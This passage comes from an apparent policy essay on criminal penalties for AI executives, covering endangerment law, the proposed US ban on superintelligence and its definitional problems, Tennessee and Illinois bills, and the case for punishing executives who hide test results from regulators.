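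All three tests are weak in the same way, because nobody commits these crimes unless somebody dies. If a hundred executives each took an independent 1 per cent risk of a fatal disaster, about 99 would never face a charge. Even if every disaster led to a conviction and Japan's maximum sentence of five years, each executive would face an expected 18 days in prison. The worst disasters might also leave no court able to hold a trial.

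### Offences that do not require a death

Legislators can instead punish people for creating the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, whether or not anyone is hurt. A separate provision covers risking a catastrophe through fire, explosives, poison gas or other means of causing widespread harm. It also covers someone who recklessly fails to take reasonable measures against a catastrophe despite knowing of a legal duty to take them. The drafters were not thinking of software, so a court might well refuse to apply these offences to dangers created by an AI model.

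A one-year sentence with a 10 per cent chance of conviction carries an expected term of 36 days, twice that of the five-year sentence that can be imposed only after a disaster. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but a modest penalty can deter more than a severe one if prosecutors do not have to wait for deaths.

In Britain, a court can judge how a company managed a danger without waiting for an accident. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their business, as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over bacteria in its cooling towers, without proof that anyone outside had breathed them in. A director whose consent or neglect contributed to such an offence can go to prison for up to two years. It is uncertain whether the Act's duty to the public covers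 harm done by an AI model after its release.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not passed, would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

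The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy it. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution and the loss of their charter, according to MeriTalk.

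A prosecutor using this law would have to prove that the executive knew, or recklessly ignored, that a system had a forbidden ability. Developers' own tests could often settle that. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anybody could foresee a death.

The bill's main problem is its definitions. It also prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models can already do this, so by their own account it would outlaw AI now in use. The prohibition extends to possessing or funding such a system, and reckless violations could be criminal.

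Reason also objects that the bill bases punishment on what AI systems could do, not on harm they have done, but laws against drunk driving also punish people before they cause harm. The complaint that the bill is too broad is stronger. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and nobody should face prison under a standard that unclear.

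Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, limited to AI that builds better AI. A narrower law would be easier to defend only if it defined the activity it banned. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

### For and against prison

The best argument for criminal penalties is that fines fall on the company, while the person who decides to run the risk may gain from a successful product release. An employer cannot serve a prison sentence for that person. Some people in the industry also want strict rules. Cappelletti reported that employees of several AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path.

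Criminal law also has drawbacks that fines do not. Besides discouraging tests and frank reports, it may drive developers abroad, though the bill to ban artificial superintelligence would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Legislators may also criminalise too much. A Tennessee bill introduced in December 2025 would make it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate a human being. According to the National Law Review, this would cover ordinary features of almost every major chatbot.

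A bill in the Illinois General Assembly takes nearly the opposite approach. It would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol. This would reward openness, but it would also protect a company that published a poor protocol and followed it.

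Criminal penalties are easiest to justify for executives who knowingly hide a serious test result from a regulator, lie about it, or defy an order to withdraw a model. Executives can tell when they are doing any of these things, and a court can decide whether they did without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. The penalty for hiding a test result should also cover hiding a near miss, which would require a broader definition of an incident than California's or New York's. Both states would also have to give a regulator the power to order a model's withdrawal.
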